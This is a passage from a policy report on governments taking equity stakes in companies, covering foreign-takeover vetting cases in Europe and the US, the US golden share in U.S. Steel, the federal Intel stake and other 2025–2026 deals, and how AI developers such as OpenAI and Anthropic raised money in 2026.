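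| Talgo, a Spanish train maker | Ganz-Mavag, €619 million for the whole firm (2024) | Vetoed the bid and later joined a rescue | About 8%, plus convertible bonds |
| U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel, $14.1 billion for the whole firm (2023) | Blocked the deal, then approved it with conditions | A golden share |

In each case the foreign buyer was offering to pay existing shareholders, not the firm. The banks of 2008, by contrast, sold new shares to raise money for themselves. Refusing a takeover leaves the firm with as much cash as before, so it runs short only if it also needed new money. Talgo clearly did, and U.S. Steel argued that it did.

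### Buying shares instead of refusing the buyer

STX France builds large cruise ships at Saint-Nazaire. After its South Korean parent collapsed, Fincantieri, a shipbuilder that the Italian state controls, agreed in May 2017 to buy two-thirds of the yard. The French state owned the rest. A new French government wanted Fincantieri to accept half, and Italy refused.

France used its right under an existing shareholder pact, rather than a vetting law, to buy out the other shareholders. gCaptain reported that this right would lapse at the end of July. The economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, put the cost at tens of millions of euros and said the purchase would give France time to negotiate a new pact. MarineLink quotes him as saying that the 50-50 offer was still open.

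The two countries reached an agreement that September. According to DW's *France, Italy announce shipyard deal*, Fincantieri would own 50% and the French state 34.34%, with the rest going to the warship builder Naval Group, the yard's staff and local suppliers. France would also lend Fincantieri another 1%, giving it control. If Fincantieri broke its promises on jobs, governance or intellectual property, France could take the 1% back.

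The parties abandoned the sale in January 2021, after EU competition officials had examined it for more than a year. That left the French state with about 84% of a shipyard it had bought to gain time.

Germany had even less power to refuse a buyer. 50Hertz runs the high-voltage grid in the north and east of the country, and in 2018 the Australian fund IFM put its shares in the company up for sale. State Grid first tried to buy 20% but failed when Elia, the Belgian grid operator that already owned most of 50Hertz, raised its holding to 80% (DW, *China bemoans Germany's 50Hertz 'protectionism'*, 2018). IFM then agreed to sell State Grid its remaining 20%.

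The German government could not veto State Grid's planned purchase of shares in 50Hertz because, according to The Asset, German law allowed it to review foreign purchases only for stakes of 25% or more. Elia used its right to buy the shares first and immediately resold them to KfW, a state-owned development bank. Clean Energy Wire quotes Elia as saying that KfW paid the price State Grid had agreed. Ministers called the purchase a "temporary measure", according to GPS News' *Germany buys stake in 50Hertz power firm, thwarting Chinese interest* (2018), but KfW still held the shares in 2024.

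These shares ended up in public hands because Germany's vetting rules were too weak, not too strict. If the threshold for reviewing a purchase had been lower, Germany could have refused State Grid and left IFM to find another buyer. It lowered the threshold for critical infrastructure to 10% at the end of 2018.

Spain's law left a similar gap. In September 2023 Saudi Telecom (STC), which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund controls, announced that it had bought a stake in Telefónica. Spain in English (2023) reported that the Spanish government learned of the purchase only at the last moment because the stake was just under the 10% at which a buyer needed approval. Only about half of the stake was in shares, and the rest was in derivatives, financial contracts that STC could turn into shares only with the government's consent.

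The government could have withheld that consent, but *STC accepts concessions to raise Telefonica stake to 9.9%* describes it as reluctant to block foreign investment. In December 2023 the government instead told SEPI, the holding company for the state's industrial investments, to buy a slightly larger stake than STC's. Total Telecom reports that SEPI bought 567 million shares for just under €2.3 billion, an average of €4.03 each. In November 2024 the cabinet let STC raise its voting rights to 9.97% and name a director, on conditions that the cabinet did not disclose, according to Mobile World Live.

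SEPI bought its shares from other investors, so Telefónica received none of the money. The government wanted a counterweight to STC, but the shares also gave it a say in management. In January 2025 Telefónica's board replaced its chairman after SEPI asked for a change. SEPI still owned 10% in August 2026, according to elDiario.es's *La cartera de empresas de la SEPI alcanza su máximo histórico* (2026).

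### Talgo after the veto

Ganz-Mavag, a consortium of a Hungarian train maker and a Hungarian state investment fund, bid for Talgo in March 2024. Talgo's management welcomed the offer, The Local reported, but the Spanish cabinet vetoed it on 27 August 2024. Linklaters calls the veto the first known prohibition under Spain's 2020 screening rules. The government classified the file. Freshfields' *Foreign investment monitor #9* cites press reports that Spain's secret service had raised concerns about the bidders' ties to the Hungarian government and to Russia.

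Talgo had recently rejected another offer, from the Czech engineering firm Škoda, because it considered Ganz-Mavag's more competitive, according to Railway News' *Ganz-Mavag Withdraws Talgo Bid After Government Opposition* (2024). The private equity fund Trilantic did not sell its 29.8% of Talgo until December 2025, when a Basque group bought it for €156 million. The group consists of the company of a steel executive, José Antonio Jainaga, two foundations and the Basque government (Bustos, 2025).

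At the same time, SEPI paid €45 million for 10.6 million new shares, about 8% of the company, and bought €30 million of bonds convertible into shares, according to Trenvista. Most of the public support came as loans and guarantees rather than equity. The official company gazette, BORME (2025), lists up to €650 million of loans and a €500 million line of guarantees, both partly backed by Spain's export credit agency.

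Ganz-Mavag bid €5 a share, and the Basque group paid €4.25 more than a year later. Trilantic therefore received about €28 million less than it would have from the Hungarian bid. Some of that drop may reflect bad news about Talgo rather than the loss of a bidder.

Of the five firms, Talgo comes closest to being a case where vetting led to state ownership. The government turned away a willing buyer, the firm was short of money, and public bodies supplied some of it. But Talgo would have needed money under any owner. It lost €27 million in the first half of 2026 and had net debt of €496.9 million, according to Economía Digital's *Talgo pierde 27 millones de euros en el primer semestre* (2026). It also owes the state railway company, Renfe, a €116 million penalty for late trains, so the Spanish state is now Talgo's creditor as well as its shareholder, guarantor and customer. Bolsamania's *Talgo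 pagará la multa de 116 millones de Renfe por los retrasos* (2026) reports that Renfe has agreed to wait until 2032 for the first payment.

### How a ban on buying U.S. Steel became a golden share

Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival of U.S. Steel, offered $35 a share for the company in August 2023. In December, Nippon Steel of Japan offered $55, which was 40% above the market price. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, reports that shareholders approved Nippon's offer in April 2024, but that the United Steelworkers union opposed it, as did President Biden and his election opponent, Donald Trump.

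CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, concluded that the purchase threatened national security, but its members disagreed about the remedy. They passed the decision to Biden, who blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. The two companies sued. Trump, by then back in office, ordered a new review in April.

Trump's order of 13 June 2025, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Federal Register, 2025), changed the ban on Nippon's purchase so that it applies unless the companies sign a national security agreement and keep to it. If they break the agreement, the ban applies again, even though Nippon has already paid for the company.

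In the agreement, Nippon promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel, to maintain its American production capacity and to put US citizens on its board and in key management jobs. The government also received the golden share, which has no expiry date. The share lets the government appoint a director and veto several kinds of decision, which PublicSource lists:

- reducing the promised investment
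- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- buying competing American businesses

Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the company's charter names Trump as the person whose consent is required while he is president, and requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterwards.

Nippon was paying cash, as S&P Global noted, and had promised billions more for the plants, so none of this filled a gap in private capital.

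The companies would have had little chance of overturning the golden share in court. The CFIUS statute lets officials "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition". It also stops judges from reviewing the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. In the AIG case, by contrast, the trial judge found no law that allowed the Federal Reserve to demand shares.

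The Harvard Law Review article supports the golden share, partly because the government can obtain one only if the company consents. Consent is a weak safeguard when the alternative is a ban, and the AIG judge rejected the same argument about AIG's board. The article also praises the share's flexibility, since a company can try to talk officials out of a veto, while an ordinary CFIUS agreement usually sets fixed limits. It concedes that the prospect of continued government involvement could deter buyers who pose little risk.

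### How the government has used the golden share

The golden share was first tested within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though Fortune (2025) reported it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company that Trump would use the golden share. U.S. Steel dropped the plan, and the White House confirmed its intervention on 22 September, according to TTNews' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*.

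U.S. Steel (2026) announced the following March that it had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City and hired about 400 people, citing customer demand. Closing the plant might therefore have hurt the company as well as its workers. But the government had doubled tariffs on foreign steel in June 2025, so the restart is poor evidence that officials judge the steel market better than managers do.

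A golden share pays its holder nothing, but the veto it carries can cost the company's owner a lot of money. If a plant loses $40 million a year and the government uses its veto to keep it open for five years, the owner loses $200 million. That loss doesn't appear in any public budget, so the veto is a tempting way for governments to protect jobs.

In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump put an under secretary of commerce in charge of the vetoes and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the company's board. The Obama administration, by contrast, kept government employees off the boards of the firms it rescued. Shapiro will normally lose his seat if he leaves the government, so he has a strong reason to vote as the administration wishes.

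The golden share has also affected people who never signed the agreement. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes the share's role in the union's contract talks with U.S. Steel and Cleveland-Cliffs in the summer of 2026. Labour experts thought the veto on moving jobs abroad gave the union protection it would normally have had to bargain for, and that Cleveland-Cliffs might have to offer something similar. They also expected U.S. Steel to be more cautious about raising wages, because it needs the government's permission to change many of its investment plans. The veto does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which had been one of the union's main fears.

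### Refused firms that stayed private

A search for government stakes misses the refusals that did not lead to one. Presidents have prohibited 11 foreign deals since 1990, and the purchase of U.S. Steel appears to be the only one that left the government with a share. Several firms in other countries also stayed privately owned after a refusal.

| Firm | Refused buyer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
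| Lattice Semiconductor, US | Canyon Bridge, a fund with Chinese state backing (2017) | Remained an independent listed company |
| MoneyGram, US | Ant Financial, China (2018) | Sold to the private equity firm Madison Dearborn in 2023 |
| Photonis, France | Teledyne, US (2020) | Sold to the French investment firm HLD in 2021 |
| Elmos's chip factory, Germany | Silex, a Swedish firm with a Chinese owner (2022) | Elmos agreed in 2023 to sell it to Littelfuse, a US firm |

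Shareholders did not always lose when a government refused a buyer. Lattice was worth several times the blocked bid within five years, and Elmos got a slightly better price from Littelfuse than Silex had offered. But MoneyGram's shareholders received $11 a share five years after Ant had offered them $18, and HLD paid less for Photonis than Teledyne had been willing to pay.

### What separates the two groups

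50Hertz belongs in both groups, and a shortage of acceptable buyers helps to explain why. State Grid tried twice in one year to buy 20% of the healthy company. Elia bought the shares and kept them the first time, but passed them straight to KfW the second time. It already had firm control by then, so it probably had little reason to pay for another fifth of the company. Only Elia had the right to buy the shares ahead of State Grid, so the government had no other private candidate.

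The number of buyers mattered less at Talgo and U.S. Steel, which both had alternatives, but at lower prices or with less investment. Talgo had attracted Škoda, and U.S. Steel had attracted Cleveland-Cliffs, although combining two large American steelmakers would have raised antitrust problems. U.S. Steel could also have remained an independent listed company, as Lattice did.

Governments bought stakes partly because they faced deadlines. France would have lost its right to buy the STX shares within days, and Elia's right to buy the 50Hertz shares would also have expired eventually. By contrast, Elmos could keep running its factory while it looked for another buyer, and MoneyGram went on trading for five years.

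Financial weakness could explain the government stake in Talgo but few of the others. 50Hertz was a profitable grid operator with regulated income, and Telefónica could raise money whenever it wanted. MoneyGram had heavy debts when the US government blocked its sale to Ant, yet no official proposed buying it. Customers could send money through other companies, so its failure would have done little harm to the country. Governments put public money into a weak firm only if they also think it cannot be replaced.

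The legal power to refuse a buyer separates the groups better than any of these factors. Germany could veto the sale of the Elmos factory and did not need to buy it, but it could not veto the sale of 20% of 50Hertz. France used its investment law to veto Teledyne's bid for Photonis, while at STX it relied on a pact that let it buy the shares itself. Spain had no say over the first half of STC's stake. These few well-known cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that a government with a clear right to refuse a buyer has less need to become a shareholder. Such a government can also bargain with its approval, as the United States did when it approved the sale of U.S. Steel in return for a permanent say in how the company is run.

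## The US stake in Intel and other federal stakes since 2025

Ten weeks after the US government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel, it agreed to become the largest shareholder in Intel. Unlike in the U.S. Steel case, no foreign takeover was pending. The government had promised Intel grants for making advanced chips in the United States, and it now wanted shares in return for paying the grants.

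### The terms of the Intel deal

The grants came from two programmes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises American chip factories, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department used it to award Intel up to $7.8 billion, payable as Intel reached construction milestones. A second programme, Secure Enclave, offered about $3.2 billion to make chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Intel had received $2.2 billion of the CHIPS money when it announced a new agreement on 22 August 2025.

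| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Shares | 433.3 million new common shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion |
| Payment | $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave |
| Influence | No director, and no governance or information rights |
| Votes | The government votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions |
| Warrant | Five years to buy about 240.5 million more shares at $20, but only if Intel's share of its foundry falls below 51% |
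| Earlier grants | The government gives up its rights to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it |

The foundry is the part of Intel that manufactures chips, including chips that other companies design.

The government's stake equals 9.9% of Intel's shares before the deal, or about 9% of the larger total afterwards. The government received about two-thirds of the new shares when the deal closed. The rest are in escrow until Intel meets milestones under the Secure Enclave program (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*).

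Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement. The government's price was $4.33 lower, a discount of 17.5%. At the market price, the government's stake was worth $10.7 billion, about $1.9 billion more than its official cost. President Trump boasted that he had paid "zero" for the shares, because Intel had already won the grants.

Intel's loss depends on whether the government would otherwise have paid the grants. If so, Intel gave up $10.7 billion of stock to get the money sooner and with fewer conditions. If not, Intel sold its shares at a 17.5% discount.

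### Whether Intel lacked private investors

Intel lost about $19 billion in 2024, much of it in write-downs, and its share price fell by about half that year, but it could still find investors. On 18 August 2025, four days before the government's deal, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to buy $2 billion of new Intel shares at $23 each. In September Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest $5 billion. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) gives Nvidia's price as $23.28 a share. The government would have paid another $1.1 billion for its shares at SoftBank's price.

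Intel could probably have raised the whole $8.9 billion privately by selling shares, since the stock market valued it at about $108 billion, although the sale would have hurt existing shareholders. The SoftBank and Nvidia deals do not prove this. Fortune (2025) had already written about a possible government stake before SoftBank invested, so SoftBank may have been counting on federal support. Nvidia invested after the government did, as part of an agreement to develop chips with Intel.

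Intel's foundry was more obviously short of customers, which new equity doesn't bring in. In July 2025 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed construction of a large plant in Ohio to keep spending in line with demand. Slashdot's *Intel's New Funding Came From Already-Awarded Grants. So What Happens Next?* quotes a Reuters report in which analysts doubted that the government's money would be enough for the foundry to flourish.

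The government had also caused part of any cash shortage. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* reports that the Trump administration paused the unpaid grants in March 2025 to renegotiate them. By the end of June, Intel was waiting for $850 million it had already earned, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder. The government was not replacing missing private capital when it offered Intel this withheld money in exchange for shares.

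Intel's November 2024 grant agreement did impose one form of owner vetting. Intel had to keep at least 50.1% of its foundry business if it made the business a separate private company. If the foundry was listed on the stock market and Intel was no longer its largest shareholder, Intel could sell no more than 35% of it to any one investor. Going beyond these limits could require the Commerce Department's consent.

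The limits ruled out a simple sale of the foundry to a rival chipmaker or a buyout fund, which left it dependent on the money Intel could raise. They may have deterred some buyers, but they did not stop anyone from buying a modest stake in Intel itself, as SoftBank and Nvidia did. The limits therefore explain little about why the government became a shareholder.

The August 2025 deal released Intel from its obligations under the grant agreement as far as the law allowed, and the warrant replaced them as the means of keeping the foundry in Intel's hands. The warrant is cruder than vetting, because an official who vets buyers can reject only the unsuitable ones, whereas the warrant penalises Intel for selling most of the foundry to anyone.

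### The pressure on Intel's board

On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Tan to resign over his business ties to China, which a senator had questioned in a letter to Intel's chairman. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump later said that he had asked for 10% of Intel at that meeting and that Tan had agreed to consider it.

Documents from Paisner's lawsuit became public in November 2026, and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises the magazine WIRED's account of them. David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer whom Trump later put on U.S. Steel's board, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the president expected to announce a deal that Friday.

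According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted the board's right to refuse but warned that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He added that a friendly administration could help Intel, for instance in its dealings with customers. According to the minutes, the board did not find the economic terms attractive "in their current form". The directors approved a deal two days later.

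Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both accounts could be true, since a company can win concessions while under threat, and the phrase "in their current form" suggests that the directors hoped for changes. Intel's staff wrote the notes before anyone had sued, so they are good evidence of what Shapiro said. They are weaker evidence that the directors would have refused without the pressure, because the grants were worth a lot to Intel and the administration had already stopped paying them.

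### Paisner v. Tan

Richard Paisner sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in a Delaware court in March 2026. He makes four claims:

- The directors approved the deal without properly considering whether it was lawful or what else Intel could do.
- They wasted Intel's assets by issuing shares in return for money it was already due.
- The agreement is void because no law allows the Commerce Department to take shares in Intel.
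- The voting agreement harmed other shareholders by giving the directors control of the government's votes.

He wants the court to cancel the shares and the warrant and to award damages.

The complaint about votes has some merit. If every Intel share votes and the government's block automatically supports the board, a group trying to replace the directors needs about 55% of the remaining votes instead of 50%. Paisner points out that Intel could have issued non-voting stock, which would have kept the government passive without strengthening the directors. He also argues that Intel's law firm had a conflict of interest because it had promised the government $100 million of free legal work.

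Paisner brings most of his case on Intel's behalf. The appeals court in the AIG case held that such claims belong to the company, so a shareholder can normally pursue one only if asking the board to sue would be pointless. Paisner argues that asking Intel's board would be pointless because the directors approved the deal, feared attacks from the president and gained from the voting agreement.

Paisner argues that the CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees but does not authorise the government to take equity. The Justice Department says the Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot. When Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive might later find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable".

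Intel's shareholders may find it easier to show a loss than AIG's did. The trial judge thought AIG would have gone bankrupt without its loan, whereas Intel was not close to bankruptcy and had a signed contract for much of the money. The government can reply that Intel's share price rose after the deal, though other shareholders would have received a larger part of that gain if Intel had not given the government stock.

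The Commerce Department moved the case to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel and the government filed motions to dismiss it in May, according to the docket, Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Judge Richard Andrews has set a hearing for 10 December 2026. If he decides that Paisner is not the right person to bring the suit, the legality of the stake will stay unsettled, as it did in the AIG case.

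### What the stake has been worth

Intel's share price rose almost sixfold in the ten months after the deal, then fell 60% in less than five months. The table shows the value of the government's 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow, at closing prices. The last column shows what the government would have gained by exercising the warrant if Intel had given up control of its foundry that day.

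| Date | Intel's share price | Government's shares | Gain from the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | $24.80 | $10.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $29.1 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $8.7 billion |

Phillips attributes much of the fall to a 29% drop on 30 October, the day after Intel published its outlook for the next quarter, and to a wider decline in chip shares the following week. In July Trump put the government's unrealized profit at $60 billion to $70 billion, but even at June's record price it was about $52 billion. By early November it had fallen to $15.5 billion.

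The profit is weak evidence of whether Intel needed the government. Nvidia paid more per share than the government, and its $5 billion stake was still worth about $12 billion in November. Much of the gain came from a boom in chip shares that nobody could have counted on in August 2025.

Because of the warrant, selling the foundry would have cost Intel's other shareholders about $1 billion in August 2025 and $29 billion the following June, although the country's interest in who owned the foundry had hardly changed. The government also gains or loses $433 million for every dollar Intel's share price moves, and its own decisions on tariffs, export licences and chip purchases can move that price.

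### The wider portfolio

*Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, is the fullest public record of federal stakes. It lists 37 deals worth $27.6 billion as of 30 July 2026, with Intel accounting for about a third of the money. The Commerce Department took part in 24 deals, the Defense Department in seven, the Energy Department in two, and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that mainly invests abroad, in six. Some deals involve more than one agency, so these counts overlap.

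A newer CFR estimate puts the total at about $30 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese article from late October that also cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 deals. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* put the number of companies at 41 on 1 December.

The counts differ partly because they include different things. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* includes pending deals and unused warrants but leaves out the DFC, because Congress expressly allowed that agency in 2018 to buy minority stakes. It counts a company once even if several agencies have a claim on it. CFR counts deals and includes the DFC. Both counts overstate how many companies the government owns shares in today, since some of the deals may never close and some warrants may expire.

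### MP Materials

The argument that private money was missing is strongest for MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths go into the strong magnets used in cars, missiles and robots, and China processes most of the world's supply. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of MP's preferred stock, with warrants that could bring the department's stake to about 15%.

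Private investors had good reason to hesitate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* explains that Chinese producers have cheap state finance and can sell at a loss for longer than a private competitor can. They can drive a new rival out of business before it reaches full production, then restrict supply. Suppose a mine sells 5,000 tonnes a year at $60 a kilogram but needs $90 a kilogram to cover its costs. It would lose $150 million a year and use up $400 million of new equity in less than three years, and changing the rules about who may own the mine would not help.

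The department therefore promised MP a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. The department also promised that all the magnets from MP's planned factory would have buyers for ten years, and it lent MP money to expand. The equity strengthened MP's finances, but the price floor dealt with the threat from China.

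Investors responded by buying $650 million of new shares in MP's public offering the following week. If private money was that easy to find once the price floor existed, the government may not have needed to buy shares to get the mine and factory it wanted. But the price floor made MP far more valuable, which gave the government another reason to take a stake. Without one, all of that gain would have gone to MP's existing shareholders.

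Vetting may have played a small part in the original shortage. The companies with the most money and experience in rare earths are Chinese, and the US government would be unlikely to let one of them take over the country's only mine. But the policy was meant to keep Chinese companies out, so their money would not have served that purpose.

### The quantum and chip deals of 2026

On 21 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced stakes in nine quantum computing companies, according to *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* (Moe On Margin, 2026). These companies are building machines that use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. Roytburg describes the deals as closer to outlines of terms than signed contracts.

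In late July the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven chip companies a combined $874 million of CHIPS Act money for minority stakes. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) lists up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries, $245 million for Kepler and $140 million for Multibeam, with the rest going to equipment makers. The department's standards agency said it was taking equity "to enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer".

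That reason would apply equally to a company with plenty of private investors. GlobalFoundries is a large listed manufacturer that could surely raise $300 million elsewhere. A start-up with an untested machine is more likely to lack private investors. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put $150 million into xLight, which is developing a new kind of laser for making advanced chips and does not expect to test its prototype until 2028. A company like that may go years without revenue, longer than many private funds will wait.

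A start-up might accept cheap federal money even if it could raise money elsewhere. Anyone judging these deals would need to know which private investors the company approached and what terms they offered.

### How the government obtained its stakes

The deals fall into four groups according to what the government gave in return.

| What the government gave | Companies | Evidence that private money was missing |
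|---|---|---|
| Approval of a foreign purchase | U.S. Steel | None, since the buyer was paying cash |
| Money it had already promised or lent | Intel, Lithium Americas | Weak for Intel, unclear for Lithium Americas |
| New grants | xLight, the quantum companies, the seven chip companies | Plausible for some start-ups, weak for GlobalFoundries |
| A package of equity, loans and other support for a strategic project | MP Materials, Korea Zinc | Strong for MP Materials, moderate for Korea Zinc |

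The Energy Department changed the terms of an existing loan for Lithium Americas' mine in Nevada. In return, it received a 5% stake in the company's joint venture with General Motors for the mine, and warrants to buy 5% of the company itself at one cent a share, which is almost the same as getting the shares for free.

Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company, is building a $7.4 billion smelting complex in Tennessee. It agreed to issue about $1.9 billion of its own shares, roughly a tenth of the company, to a joint venture in which the Defense Department holds 40%. The government and banks would lend another $4.7 billion. So much public lending suggests that private investors would not have paid for the complex on their own, but it may also mean that Korea Zinc could get better terms in America than for a plant at home.

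None of these deals is a clear example of vetting driving investors away and leaving the government to fill the gap, and the government didn't act as a true backstop in any of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* records that foreign investors joined the US government in some of the deals, with an Emirati state fund investing in minerals and Japanese investors in energy.

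The next federal stake could be in Nvidia, which is one of the most profitable companies in the world and does not need capital. CBS News cites a report that Trump has raised the idea.

### Arguments over the stakes

Defenders of the stakes think taxpayers should share in the gains that public money creates. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the Intel stake to a "down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state investment fund like those of Norway and Abu Dhabi. Wolf Street's *Big Fuss in the Media about the Government’s 10% Stake in Intel* asks why people who were happy to give Intel the cash now object to the public getting something back.

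This is a fair argument about new funding, and CFR accepts it, because a grant to a mining company may mostly enrich its existing owners.

The argument is weaker for Intel, because the public was already getting something in return for the grants. Intel had to build factories to get the money, and the Commerce Department could withhold payments if the company missed its deadlines. The new deal removed most of those conditions. LPE Project, a left-leaning legal forum, objects that taxpayers became Intel's largest shareholder while promising to stay silent about how it is run. The government now earns more if Intel prospers, but it has less power to make Intel build in Ohio.

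Critics on the right worry instead that the government will interfere too much. S&P Global (2025) quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who calls state-owned companies "slow, bloated and unproductive" and would rather help Intel with long-term contracts, faster permits or lower taxes. But the government owns about 9% of Intel and must normally vote with management, so evidence about companies that the state runs may not apply to Intel.

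Usha Haley, a business professor in the same article, expects politicians to push for factories in battleground states. Ann Skeet, an ethics specialist, suggests that the administration could let other companies sell to China only if they used Intel's chips or factories. The government could do this without voting its shares, by using its regulatory powers to help a company it partly owns. Shapiro's remark about customers gives this worry some basis, although it does not show that officials carried out any such plan.

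The same conflict could harm Intel's competitors. CFR warns that a government invested in one company may hesitate to support a better rival or a new technology that would make that company's product obsolete. This hesitation would be harmful even if every federal stake made a profit.

### Legal authority and disclosure

Congress has given few agencies clear permission to own shares. Laura Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, named the DFC and the Small Business Administration in the Financial Times as agencies that have it. For deals by the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments, the administration relies on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and other supply-chain laws. Earlier administrations used those laws to offer grants, loans and subsidies. Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped draft the basis of the CHIPS Act, has said that Congress never meant it to give the government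 a large stake in Intel. A ruling against the Intel deal would also threaten many of the Commerce Department's later deals.

Taylor-Kale still favours government equity for industries that matter to national defence, as long as Congress sets rules for it. She wrote in July 2026 that Congress was considering a change to the Defense Production Act that would formally authorise such stakes.

The government's holdings are also hard to trace. No agency publishes an official list of them (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). Listed companies such as Intel have to disclose their deals to investors, but private ones such as xLight make no such filings. The budget treats share purchases as ordinary spending and has little means of recording their later value, so no budget document shows how the value of the Intel stake has risen and fallen.

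Responsibility for a single company can also be split between agencies. USA Rare Earth agreed to give the Commerce Department 16.1 million shares and 17.6 million warrants for up to $277 million in funding and $1.3 billion in loans. The DFC may end up with shares too, because USA Rare Earth is buying a Brazilian mine in which the DFC has warrants. CFR asks who would then decide how to vote the shares or when to sell them.

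The secrecy makes conflicts of interest harder to rule out. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets through a trust. But the president can influence Intel's fortunes through trade policy, federal contracts and the government's stake.

The 2008 law that created TARP also set up a special inspector general and the Congressional Oversight Panel. Roytburg found no equivalent for the stakes the government has taken since 2025.

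## Whether owner vetting would push AI developers toward state ownership

Vetting the owners of AI developers could lead to state ownership only if the developers ran short of private money. They had plenty in 2026, when three of them, or their parent companies, agreed to sell about $320 billion of shares in four deals. That is more than 1.5 times what the Treasury put into banks through the Capital Purchase Program.

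### How AI developers raise money

| Developer | Sale in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private sale, March | $122 billion, part of it conditional | $852 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Public offering, June | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| OpenAI | Private sale, November | $15 billion by 12 November | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | Public offering and private sale, November | $107 billion | $1.5 trillion |

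Only part of SpaceX's $75 billion (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*) will go to AI, because the company also builds rockets and satellites. Google and Meta train advanced models too, but the parent companies fund that work, so their AI labs sell no shares of their own.

Most of the money goes on computing power. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres in July.

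Anthropic can easily pay the next year's bill. It held $131 billion before it went public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales. The total, about $248 billion, is three and a half times what falls due in the year. But the full $900 billion is more than three times its cash, so most of that money will have to come from customers or new investors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

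Large technology firms are AI developers' biggest backers and often their suppliers. After the November sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces.

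Foreign sovereign funds play a smaller part. Converge Digest lists MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, among the firms that co-led OpenAI's March round, and Circlo also names Singapore's state-owned Temasek. Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic too. But the seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately in November all make chips or sell computing power, and none is a sovereign fund.

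The autumn fall in AI shares tested this support. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, and The Next Web called it the biggest sell-off in AI stocks for months. OpenAI had already postponed its stock market listing and was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). Investors wired the first $11 billion the day after the Nasdaq's fall, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a total of $15 billion six days later.

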